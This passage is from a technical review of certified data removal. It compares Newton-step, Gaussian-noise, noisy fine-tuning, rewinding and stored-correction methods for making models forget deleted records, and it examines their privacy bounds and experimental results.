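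Neel and colleagues say their fresh noise also protects against an attacker who has the models from before and after a deletion, but by their own formulas, the noise can be too small for that. When the steps cut the distance to a tenth, the noise is enough to hide a shift of about 0.44 units, but deleting a single record can move the minimum by one unit.

### When there are as many features as records

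The bounds above treat the smallest curvature as fixed while the dataset grows. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues call this unrealistic when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records. They keep the total penalty fixed in that setting, so each record's share of it provides a curvature of only about 1/n. With λ = 1/n, Sekhari and colleagues' bound becomes 2ML²m²n, which gets worse as the dataset grows.

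Zou and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the error of one Newton step after removing one record is at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A second step lowers this bound to about 1/n. In their simulations of logistic regression, the error shrank like d^(−0.5) after one step and like d^(−1.5) after two. The two-step rate is faster than the one they proved.

An error that shrinks like d^(−0.5) sounds harmless, but the noise that hides it is much larger than the error. Zou and colleagues want a certificate without a δ, so they use a version of Laplace noise whose typical length is:

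length of the noise ≈ d × error / ε

The next table shows the effect when d equals n and ε is 1, again without constants. The last column gives the typical change in a new record's score, the number that logistic regression converts into a probability.

| Features | Newton steps | Error | Length of the noise | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
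| 100 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The scores are typically around 1 in this setting, so after one step the noise is about as large as the signal, and more data does not help. After two steps, the noise is negligible.

The simulations support this. With an ε of 0.1 and as many features as records, one step plus noise badly distorted the model's losses, while two steps plus noise kept them close to those of the retrained model. To set the noise, the researchers retrained without each of a random sample of records and measured the largest error. An operator who did the same would lose the time that unlearning is meant to save.

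Removing more records at once takes more steps. With a million records, Zou and colleagues' formula gives two steps for one deletion, three for nine and four for 30. The theory requires the number of deletions to stay well below the cube root of the number of records, which is 100 here.

### Whether the second step is necessary

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, reach the opposite conclusion in the same setting, although three of the researchers worked on both papers. They attribute the difference to the noise rather than the Newton step. With d features, Gaussian noise has a typical length of √d × error / ε, compared with d × error / ε for the noise in the other paper. With 10,000 features, one step with Gaussian noise changes a new record's score by about 0.01 instead of 1.

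Gaussian noise cannot meet a certificate without a δ, so Pandey and colleagues define a different certificate. It requires that telling removal from retraining be at least as hard for an attacker as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean ε, where both distributions have standard deviation 1.

They simulated logistic regressions with 500 to 5,000 features, as many records as features, and an ε of 0.75. They measured how much the loss on new records differed between the updated and retrained models. With one step and Laplace noise, the difference stayed about the same as the number of features, d, grew, but with Gaussian noise it shrank roughly like d^(−0.5), whether they removed one, five or ten records.

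The same ε does not give the same protection under the two certificates. At a false positive rate of 1%, an ε of 0.75 lets an attacker identify up to 2.1% of removed records under the older definition and 5.8% under the Gaussian one. Part of the Gaussian method's advantage therefore comes from a weaker guarantee, but not all of it, since the gap between the methods widened as the number of features grew.

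On real data, the choice of certificate mattered only when there were many features. The Laplace, Gaussian and (ε, δ) versions performed about equally well at telling 3s from 4s in MNIST, with 1,200 records and 784 features. The Gaussian version performed better on film reviews, with 1,579 records and 3,161 features.

Pandey and colleagues guarantee accuracy only if the number of deletions stays well below the fourth root of the number of records, which is about 32 for a million records. The certificates in both papers can also fail for a small share of unusual datasets.

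### Deleted records that the model still predicts well

An operator does not have to fix the number of steps in advance. Doikov and Koloskova work out how many steps it takes to reach any chosen accuracy, and find that this depends largely on the deleted records. With an ordinary squared penalty, they prove:

distance between the original and retrained parameters ≤ (share of data removed / μ) × G

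Here μ is the strength of the penalty, and G is the length of the gradient of the average loss on the deleted records, including the penalty, at the retrained parameters. If the retrained model predicts the deleted records well, G is small and the original model is already close to the target. If the operator removes 1% of the data and μ is 0.01, the distance is at most G.

The main term in the number of Newton steps grows with the square root of (share removed × prediction error / μ). Here the prediction error is the original model's, which the operator can measure before starting. The number of plain gradient steps also depends on the size of the inputs and can be much higher.

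The number of Newton steps needed depends only logarithmically on the number of features, ε, δ and the target accuracy. An operator with many features can therefore take a few more steps to make the error tiny, then add very little noise. For the same reason, two steps succeed where one fails in Zou and colleagues' setting. But each step still requires a d × d Hessian, which becomes impractical long before the number of steps does.

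Doikov and Koloskova also fit the noise to the data. Suppose one feature appears in 10,000 retained records and another in 100, each with the value 1 and never together. The standard deviation of the noise is σ/100 for the common feature's weight and σ/10 for the rare one's. The rare feature's weight gets ten times as much noise, compared with about three times under the Fisher method. The paper contains no experiments, and its proofs assume that the original model is at the exact minimum.

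### Requests made after seeing the model

SISA's guarantee, like many others, holds only if deletion requests do not depend on the published model. Requests that do are called adaptive. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives a plausible example, in which security researchers demonstrate an attack on a minority group and members of that group then ask for deletion.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, by Gupta, Jung and colleagues, shows how deletion requests that depend on a model's earlier outputs can break even an exact method. Suppose a dataset contains 300 different records, each stored twice, and SISA divides the 600 copies at random among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for records it has seen and a blank for all others. A majority vote gets a record right only if its two copies landed in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300.

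Suppose the people behind those 200 records ask for deletion because the model recognises them. SISA removes both copies of each record and leaves the rest in their old shards. Each of the remaining 100 records has both copies in the same shard, so the vote gets all 100 wrong. Full retraining would divide the data into shards again and get about 67 right. It would almost never get all 100 wrong, so no useful ε can bound the difference between the two procedures.

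The guarantee fails because the published predictions reveal how the operator divided the data, and the deletion requests then depend on that division. Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks trained with SISA on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They guessed which shard each record belonged to by finding the network that was most confident about it, then deleted the records that seemed to belong to half of the shards. Afterwards the networks for those shards tended to be less accurate than the others, which would not happen with full retraining.

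A method avoids the problem if its training involves no randomness, or if all the randomness its guarantee relies on comes after the request. Sekhari and colleagues' method and the basic version of Descent-to-Delete meet this condition. Gupta and colleagues also include Guo and colleagues' method, but its random term does not seem to fit, because the operator draws it before training and keeps it during removal.

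For example, training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a random term b gives 4 − b/8, and removing the 10 gives 2 − b/6. The person behind the 10 might know the other numbers and ask for deletion only if the published value is so low that b must be in the top 0.1% of its distribution. If they ask, the model after removal is certain to be in a range that retraining with a new b would reach only once in 1,000 tries. That is a ratio of 1,000, while a certificate with an ε of 1 allows at most about 2.7, apart from δ. Few people would know enough to do this, but the proof does not rule it out.

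Gupta and colleagues fix this by hiding the random choices made in training. The operator adds randomness to the vote among the shards' models, so that the published predictions satisfy differential privacy with respect to those choices rather than the training records. Deletion requests based on the predictions can then depend only slightly on how the operator divided the data, and a guarantee for non-adaptive requests extends to adaptive ones with a somewhat larger ε and δ.

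Each prediction reveals a little more, so the operator needs a budget for predictions as well. With a total ε of 0.5, an ε of 0.001 for each prediction and a δ of one in a million, the operator has to retrain everything after 2,261 predictions, which a busy service could make in minutes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's constants make the guarantee useless in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, modest noise in training defeated their attack on SISA with only a small loss of accuracy, even though there was too little noise for the theorem to apply. Cianfarani and Cohen note that definitions that don't account for adaptive requests are still popular.

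## Certified unlearning for neural networks

In 2020, Graves and colleagues expected certified removal to fail on deep networks, and Guo and colleagues' proof covered only the last layer, which is linear. Researchers have since found several ways to certify removal for whole networks. But the networks are small by current standards, and in most of the experiments ε is so large that the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

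### What breaks without convexity

A model with one parameter can illustrate the difficulties. Suppose the loss on the retained data is (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak between them at 0. Suppose also that after the first training step, w is 0.01 with a certain record in the data and −0.01 without it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies a small w by about 1.1, so the gap of 0.02 grows to about 0.35 after 30 more steps. The original model ends up at 1 and the retrained model at −1, even if the record has no influence after the first step. On a strongly convex loss, the gap would have shrunk because both runs would approach the same minimum.

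Continued training cannot correct this model, because w = 1 is also a minimum of the loss on the retained data. The gradient there is zero, so a Newton step also leaves w at 1. The gradient residual, which Guo and colleagues use to bound the error, is therefore zero even though the two models are 2 apart.

A Newton step can also go wrong if the network stopped training early, because the step divides the gradient by the curvature. At w = 0.58 the curvature is only 0.009, so the step moves w to about 42. At w = 0.2 the curvature is −0.88, and the step moves w to −0.018, almost onto the peak.

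### Newton steps with a modified Hessian

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, made two changes to the Newton method. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction before inverting the Hessian, and during training they keep the length of the parameter vector at or below a limit C. In the example, a λ of 2 would take w from 0.58 to 0.77 and from 0.2 to 0.37, both closer to the minimum at 1. The operator then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining distance from the retrained model. With an exact inverse, they prove:

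distance ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + smallest curvature)

M limits how quickly the Hessian can change. The bound is weak, because any two models whose parameter vectors have length at most C are within 2C of each other, whatever data they trained on. If the smallest curvature is zero or negative, as it usually is in a network, the formula never gives less than 2C, so an operator who skipped the Newton step and only added noise would get a certificate at least as strong.

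For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with C = 20, the calculated bound was 390 at λ = 10 and 44 at λ = 10,000. Both exceed 2C, which is 40. The measured distance from the retrained network was about 26 in both cases, even though a larger λ makes the step smaller. The step therefore probably did little to bring the network closer to the retrained one.

Inverting a network's Hessian exactly takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the step from the curvature of randomly chosen records. On a small MNIST network, this was 470 times as fast as the exact calculation. The estimate adds a term to the bound. They later corrected that term by multiplying part of it by λ + L, where L is the largest rate at which the gradient can change. The published bounds still match the old formula. By a rough calculation, the corrected formula would put them in the thousands. Zhang and colleagues say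 the correction does not affect their conclusions.

In the experiments, ε ranged from 100 to 5,000 and δ from 0.1 to 1. With an ε of 100, one procedure could be about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other to produce a given model, and a δ of 1 sets no limit on how much the two procedures can differ.

The updated networks were about as accurate as retrained ones. After 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images were deleted, test accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 82.4% for retraining. For a ResNet-18 on SVHN, the figures were 92.9% and 93.3%. But the updated network still classified the deleted CIFAR-10 images much like training images. Its accuracy on them fell only from 88.0% to 87.8%, while the retrained network's accuracy was 82.7%.

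Zhang and colleagues also ran the 2021 attack that compares the models from before and after a deletion. On CIFAR-10, the attack's area under the curve was 0.87 against their method and 0.89 against retraining. They trained the attack on retrained shadow models, which may have made it less effective against their method. The updated network took 25 epochs to relearn the deleted images, compared with 17 for the retrained one, so by this measure their method went further than retraining.

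The method was more than ten times as fast as retraining in these tests. Other researchers later tested it on a small network for hospital records, where it took 294 seconds, compared with 266 seconds for training the network from scratch.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid the Hessian and make no assumption about the loss or about how the operator trained the original model. The operator first shrinks the parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer than that. Then come some steps of continued training on the retained data, with two additions. The operator clips each gradient, shrinking it to length C₁ if it is longer, and adds fresh Gaussian noise after every step:

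new w = w − η · (clipped gradient + λw) + noise

The λw term is an optional penalty on large weights. The operator runs these steps (fewer than 100 in the experiments), then switches to ordinary training to restore accuracy. This training cannot weaken the certificate because it does not use the deleted data.

The argument for why the noisy steps work compares two runs, one starting from the original model and the other from a model that never saw the deleted data. After the initial shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use the same retained data, but their gradients can differ because their parameters differ. Clipping limits that difference to 2C₁, so each step can widen the gap by at most 2ηC₁. The gap can therefore grow at most linearly with the number of steps, rather than exponentially as in the two-valley example.

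The noise hides the gap a little at a time. If the gap is 2 and the gradients happen to be equal, noise added once would have to hide a shift of 2, but noise added over 100 steps only has to hide a shift of 0.02 at each step. Privacy loss grows with the square of each shift, so 100 shifts of 0.02 lose as much privacy as one shift of 0.2. The noise at each step can therefore be a tenth as strong as noise added once. The total noise is the same in both cases, but when it is spread over 100 steps, the gradient steps can repair some of the damage between additions.

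Without the penalty, this much noise is enough:

σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

T is the number of noisy steps. More steps help until T reaches C₀/(ηC₁), after which the differences between gradients matter more than the starting gap. The penalty shrinks the starting gap much faster, since each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The proof with the penalty requires it to shrink the parameters by at least half at every step.

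In a second version, the operator clips the whole parameter vector to length C₂ at every step, then adds noise. For a fixed ε, each step multiplies δ by a constant below 1. With ε = 1 and σ = 2C₂, that constant is about 0.13, so six steps bring δ from 1 to below 0.00001.

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions with an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, which is a meaningful guarantee. They trained a network with about 4,000 parameters on MNIST and one with 20,000 on CIFAR-10, then had each unlearn a random 10% of its training data. The table shows how many epochs it took to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

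| Accuracy | Retraining | One dose of noise, then training | Noisy fine-tuning, clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

With clipped gradients, unlearning saves 33% compared with retraining at the lowest accuracy target, 44% at the middle one and 23% at the highest. Even 50% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10.

It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from the original model. The proof covers any two starting models of length at most C₀, so one of them could have every parameter at zero. With an ε of 1, an outcome that is almost certain when starting from the original model must also happen at least about 37% of the time when starting from the zero model. The certificate therefore limits what the noisy steps can preserve from the retained data as well as from the deleted data.

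In one CIFAR-10 run, the penalty halved the parameters at each of 30 noisy steps, which reduces the direct contribution of the original parameters to about a billionth. Accuracy collapsed, then exceeded that of retraining after about one epoch of ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survived. But adding noise only once also beat retraining, even though their formula makes the noise in each parameter nearly ten times as strong as C₀, the maximum length of the whole original parameter vector. The noise may be a better starting point than the usual random one. Running the same procedure from a blank model would settle this, but the baselines do not include such a run.

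The method saved less compute on larger networks. Koloskova and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and added a three-layer network on top. Only the added layers were trained on private data, so the certificate covers the whole model. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% fewer than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34. Differentially private training stayed at or below 20% on CIFAR-100 for all 50 epochs, even with an ε of 50, because its noise has to protect all the deleted records as a group.

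### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, go back to an earlier point in training. The operator saves a checkpoint K steps before the end of the original run, which has T steps in all. To delete m of the n records, the operator loads the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retained data, and adds Gaussian noise. Setting K to T gives full retraining. The strength of the noise is:

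σ = (2mG / (nL)) · h(K) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K

G is the largest gradient of any record. The first factor of h(K) bounds how far the deleted data can have moved the path by the checkpoint, and the second bounds how much the remaining K steps can magnify that shift.

Rewinding part of the way may achieve little. In the two-valley example, a checkpoint from just after the first step is at 0.01, and training from there still ends at 1 instead of −1, so only going back to the very start helps. The formula's bound on the distance from the retrained model also falls little unless most of the training is rewound. Mu and Klabjan's smaller network, which predicts how long patients stay in hospital, trained for about 3,600 steps. With the reported constants and 1% of the data deleted, its bound is about 104 without rewinding, 98 after rewinding halfway,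 and 51 after rewinding 90% of the way. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, the halfway version would need a σ of about 475.

Mu and Klabjan used a σ of 0.01 in their main comparisons. They acknowledge that they got reasonable accuracy only at very high values of ε, where ε is useful for comparing settings but has no specific theoretical meaning.

Their larger test uses a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They deleted all the photographs of some of these people, about 2% of the data, which is closer to real requests than deleting random images. Every figure in the table is an area under the curve, and each attack is meant to distinguish the deleted people's photographs from those of people outside the training data.

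| Network | Test data | Deleted data | Attack on updated model | Attack on both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.984 | 0.946 | 0.497 | 0.810 |
| Retrained, with noise | 0.941 | 0.887 | 0.516 | 0.759 |
| Rewound 37% | 0.978 | 0.960 | 0.518 | 0.796 |
| Rewound 37%, with noise | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.520 | 0.678 |
| Continued training | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.601 | 0.850 |

Even without noise, the network rewound 37% of the way was closer to the retrained network than the one produced by continued training. The improvement was not steady, though. Without noise, the attack on the updated model scored 0.63 after a 19% rewind and 0.60 after a 44% rewind. Noise accounts for most of the lost accuracy and most of the protection against an attacker who has both models.

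Rewinding 19% of the way took 0.91 hours, and the original training took 4.57 hours. The original training was slow partly because the method requires a constant learning rate without momentum, and because Mu and Klabjan used large batches to approximate the full-batch training in their proof. They also trained the same kind of network for Zhang and colleagues' method, using a faster optimizer. That training took 0.58 hours, and the network scored slightly higher on the test data. An operator free to train that way could retrain from scratch in less time than the rewinding took.

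The method needs only about 90 MB of storage for the final model and one checkpoint. An operator who saved no checkpoint can estimate one by solving the gradient steps backwards. In Mu and Klabjan's tests, this worked fairly well for up to half of the training run and then became unstable.

### Rewinding compared with descending

Continuing from the final model, as in Descent-to-Delete, is called descending. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, compare the two approaches for stochastic gradient descent, which the first rewinding proof did not cover. In the analysis they match the random batches of the two runs as closely as possible, so that the runs differ only where a batch contains deleted data. If training also keeps the parameters within a fixed region, rewinding leaves an average gap of at most:

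convex loss: 2ηGm(T − K) / n

any smooth loss: 2Gm((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K) / (nL)

The next table applies these formulas to a 1,000-step run in which the operator deletes 0.1% of the data, the learning rate is 0.01, and G and L both equal 1.

| Share of training repeated | Bound, convex loss | Bound, any smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 41.9 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 41.6 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 26.4 |
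| 99% | 0.0002 | 4.0 |

Repeating half of the training cuts the bound in half for a convex loss but barely changes it for a neural network. These bounds describe the worst case, and real training runs may diverge much less.

Mu and Klabjan prove a guarantee for descending only when the loss is strongly convex. In that case, descending can have a tighter bound than rewinding, because the unlearning and retraining runs approach the same minimum. It can also take longer than retraining if the random starting point for retraining is close to that minimum. Rewinding always takes fewer steps than retraining.

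The noise is a serious obstacle in practice. The proof for rewinding bounds the average gap, and turning this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ multiplies the noise by 1/δ, which is 100,000 when δ is 0.00001. For descending, the factor is 1/√δ, or about 316. The paper contains no experiments.

Mu and Klabjan also note that noisy fine-tuning meets a weaker definition of unlearning than rewinding does. The fine-tuning certificate compares the updated model with the result of the same noisy procedure on a model that never saw the deleted data, not with an ordinary retrained model. An outsider still could not tell whether the deleted data had been in the training set, but the released model might differ noticeably from a retrained one.

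### One stored correction for each record

*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* does nearly all its computation before the first deletion request. After training, the operator calculates a correction for every record, an estimate of how the final parameters would change if that record had been absent. To delete a record, the operator adds its correction to the parameters, then Gaussian noise. To delete several, the operator adds all their corrections.

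Leaving a record out shifts the parameters at every step whose batch includes it. The shift equals the learning rate η times the record's gradient, divided by the batch size. Each later step multiplies this shift by (I − η · Hessian). The correction is the sum of these shifts as they stand at the end of training.

The difference shows in the amnesiac unlearning example with batches {3, 10} and {1, 2}, where training ended at 2.375. Without the 10, the value after the first step would have been 2.5 lower, and the second step would have halved that gap to 1.25. Applying the correction of −1.25 gives 1.125. Retraining gives the same value if, as this method assumes, a batch that has lost a record takes a correspondingly smaller step. Subtracting the stored update instead gave −0.875.

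Each correction is as large as the model. For a ResNet-18 with 50,000 training images, the corrections would take up about 2.2 TB. For ten epochs in batches of 64, amnesiac unlearning would need about 350 GB and DeltaGrad about 700 GB. Longer training doesn't increase the space the corrections need, but they take up less than amnesiac unlearning's log only if there are more epochs than records in a batch. The operator also has to store a copy of the model from every training step while calculating the corrections. Because the corrections can reveal private information, the paper suggests that people keep their own and submit them with a deletion request.

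The proof holds for non-convex losses, but its error bound contains a factor that grows or shrinks with every training step. The factor shrinks when the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is suitable, but it can grow exponentially when a network's loss has negative curvature, for the same reason that two training runs can diverge.

The main network test used a network with 21,840 parameters on MNIST, with an ε of 100 and a δ of 0.1. After 20% of the records were deleted one at a time, accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.75% for retraining. Two earlier methods that use the full Hessian reached about 83%. The deletions took 0.027 seconds in total, but preparing the corrections took 534 seconds. The reported speed-up implies that retraining after every request would have taken about 690 seconds, so the method mainly makes deletion immediate and saves little computation overall. The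 dataset was probably small, since the 0.08 GB of storage matches about 1,000 records.

The researchers also report that their method resisted LiRA, the per-example membership attack. An attack that used both the model from before unlearning and the one from after succeeded against full retraining and against their method without noise. Adding noise reduced this leak with little loss of accuracy, but the corresponding ε for the network was above 120.

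On the celebrity photographs, Mu and Klabjan needed 4.2 days for training and preparation, and 136 GB of storage, even though they calculated corrections only for the records they planned to delete.

### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What the proof limits | What the operator stores besides the model and retained data | ε and δ | Result compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Newton step, Zhang and colleagues | Distance from a retrained model of limited length | Deleted data, until the step is finished | ε 100 to 5,000, δ 0.1 to 1 | CIFAR-10: 83.0% accuracy against 82.4% |
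| Noisy fine-tuning, Koloskova and colleagues | Difference from the same procedure without the deleted data | Nothing | ε 1, δ 0.00001 | CIFAR-10: 50% accuracy after 23 epochs against 30 |
| Rewinding, Mu and Klabjan | Distance from a model retrained from the same start | One checkpoint | ε very high | Celebrity photographs, rewound 37%: area under the curve 0.953 against 0.984 |
| Stored corrections, *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* | Distance from a model retrained with the same batches | One correction per record (retained data not needed) | ε 100, δ 0.1 | MNIST: 91.5% accuracy against 93.75% |

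### Which constants an operator can calculate

A certificate can be no more reliable than the numbers used to compute it. Noisy fine-tuning has the most reliable inputs of the four, because the operator chooses every number in the formula, including the clipping lengths, the learning rate and the number of steps.

The other proofs depend on properties of the loss that nobody knows for a real network. Zhang and colleagues set L and M to 1 by hand and the smallest curvature to 0, which assumes that the loss has no negative curvature at the trained model. Their theorem also requires λ to be larger than the largest curvature, but they used a λ of 1 for the MNIST network, whose largest curvature they estimated at about 12. They argue that a smaller λ still gives a valid but looser bound, and acknowledge that the calculated ε and δ can be imprecise.

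Mu and Klabjan estimate their constants from samples. For G they take the largest batch gradient seen during training, though the proof needs a limit on each individual record's gradient. For L they add small random changes to the trained parameters 100 times and take the largest ratio, which could miss sharper curvature elsewhere on the path. The published formula inverts this ratio, dividing the change in the parameters by the change in the gradient. That may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the noise level is wrong. To make L meaningful, they replaced the network's usual activation function, whose slope jumps at zero, with a smooth one.

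The bound for stored corrections depends on the curvature at every step of training, which is just as hard to know. If any of these constants is set too low, the model may leak more than its ε and δ allow.

### The largest networks with a certificate

The largest certified network of stated size in this work is Mu and Klabjan's ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, but its ε is too high to protect anyone. At an ε of 1, the largest network with every layer trained on private data has 20,000 parameters. Koloskova and colleagues expect scaling to be difficult because the total noise grows with the number of parameters.

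Mu and Klabjan also tried rewinding, without noise or an ε, on Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a set of instructions for three epochs and then deleted the mathematical tasks. They measured forgetting by how closely the model's answers to those tasks matched the reference answers. Retraining scored 0.0935, one epoch of continued training scored 0.1035, and rewinding scored 0.1009 with one repeated epoch and 0.1020 with two. These differences are too small to establish that rewinding works better, and the test did not cover what the model had learned about mathematics before fine-tuning.
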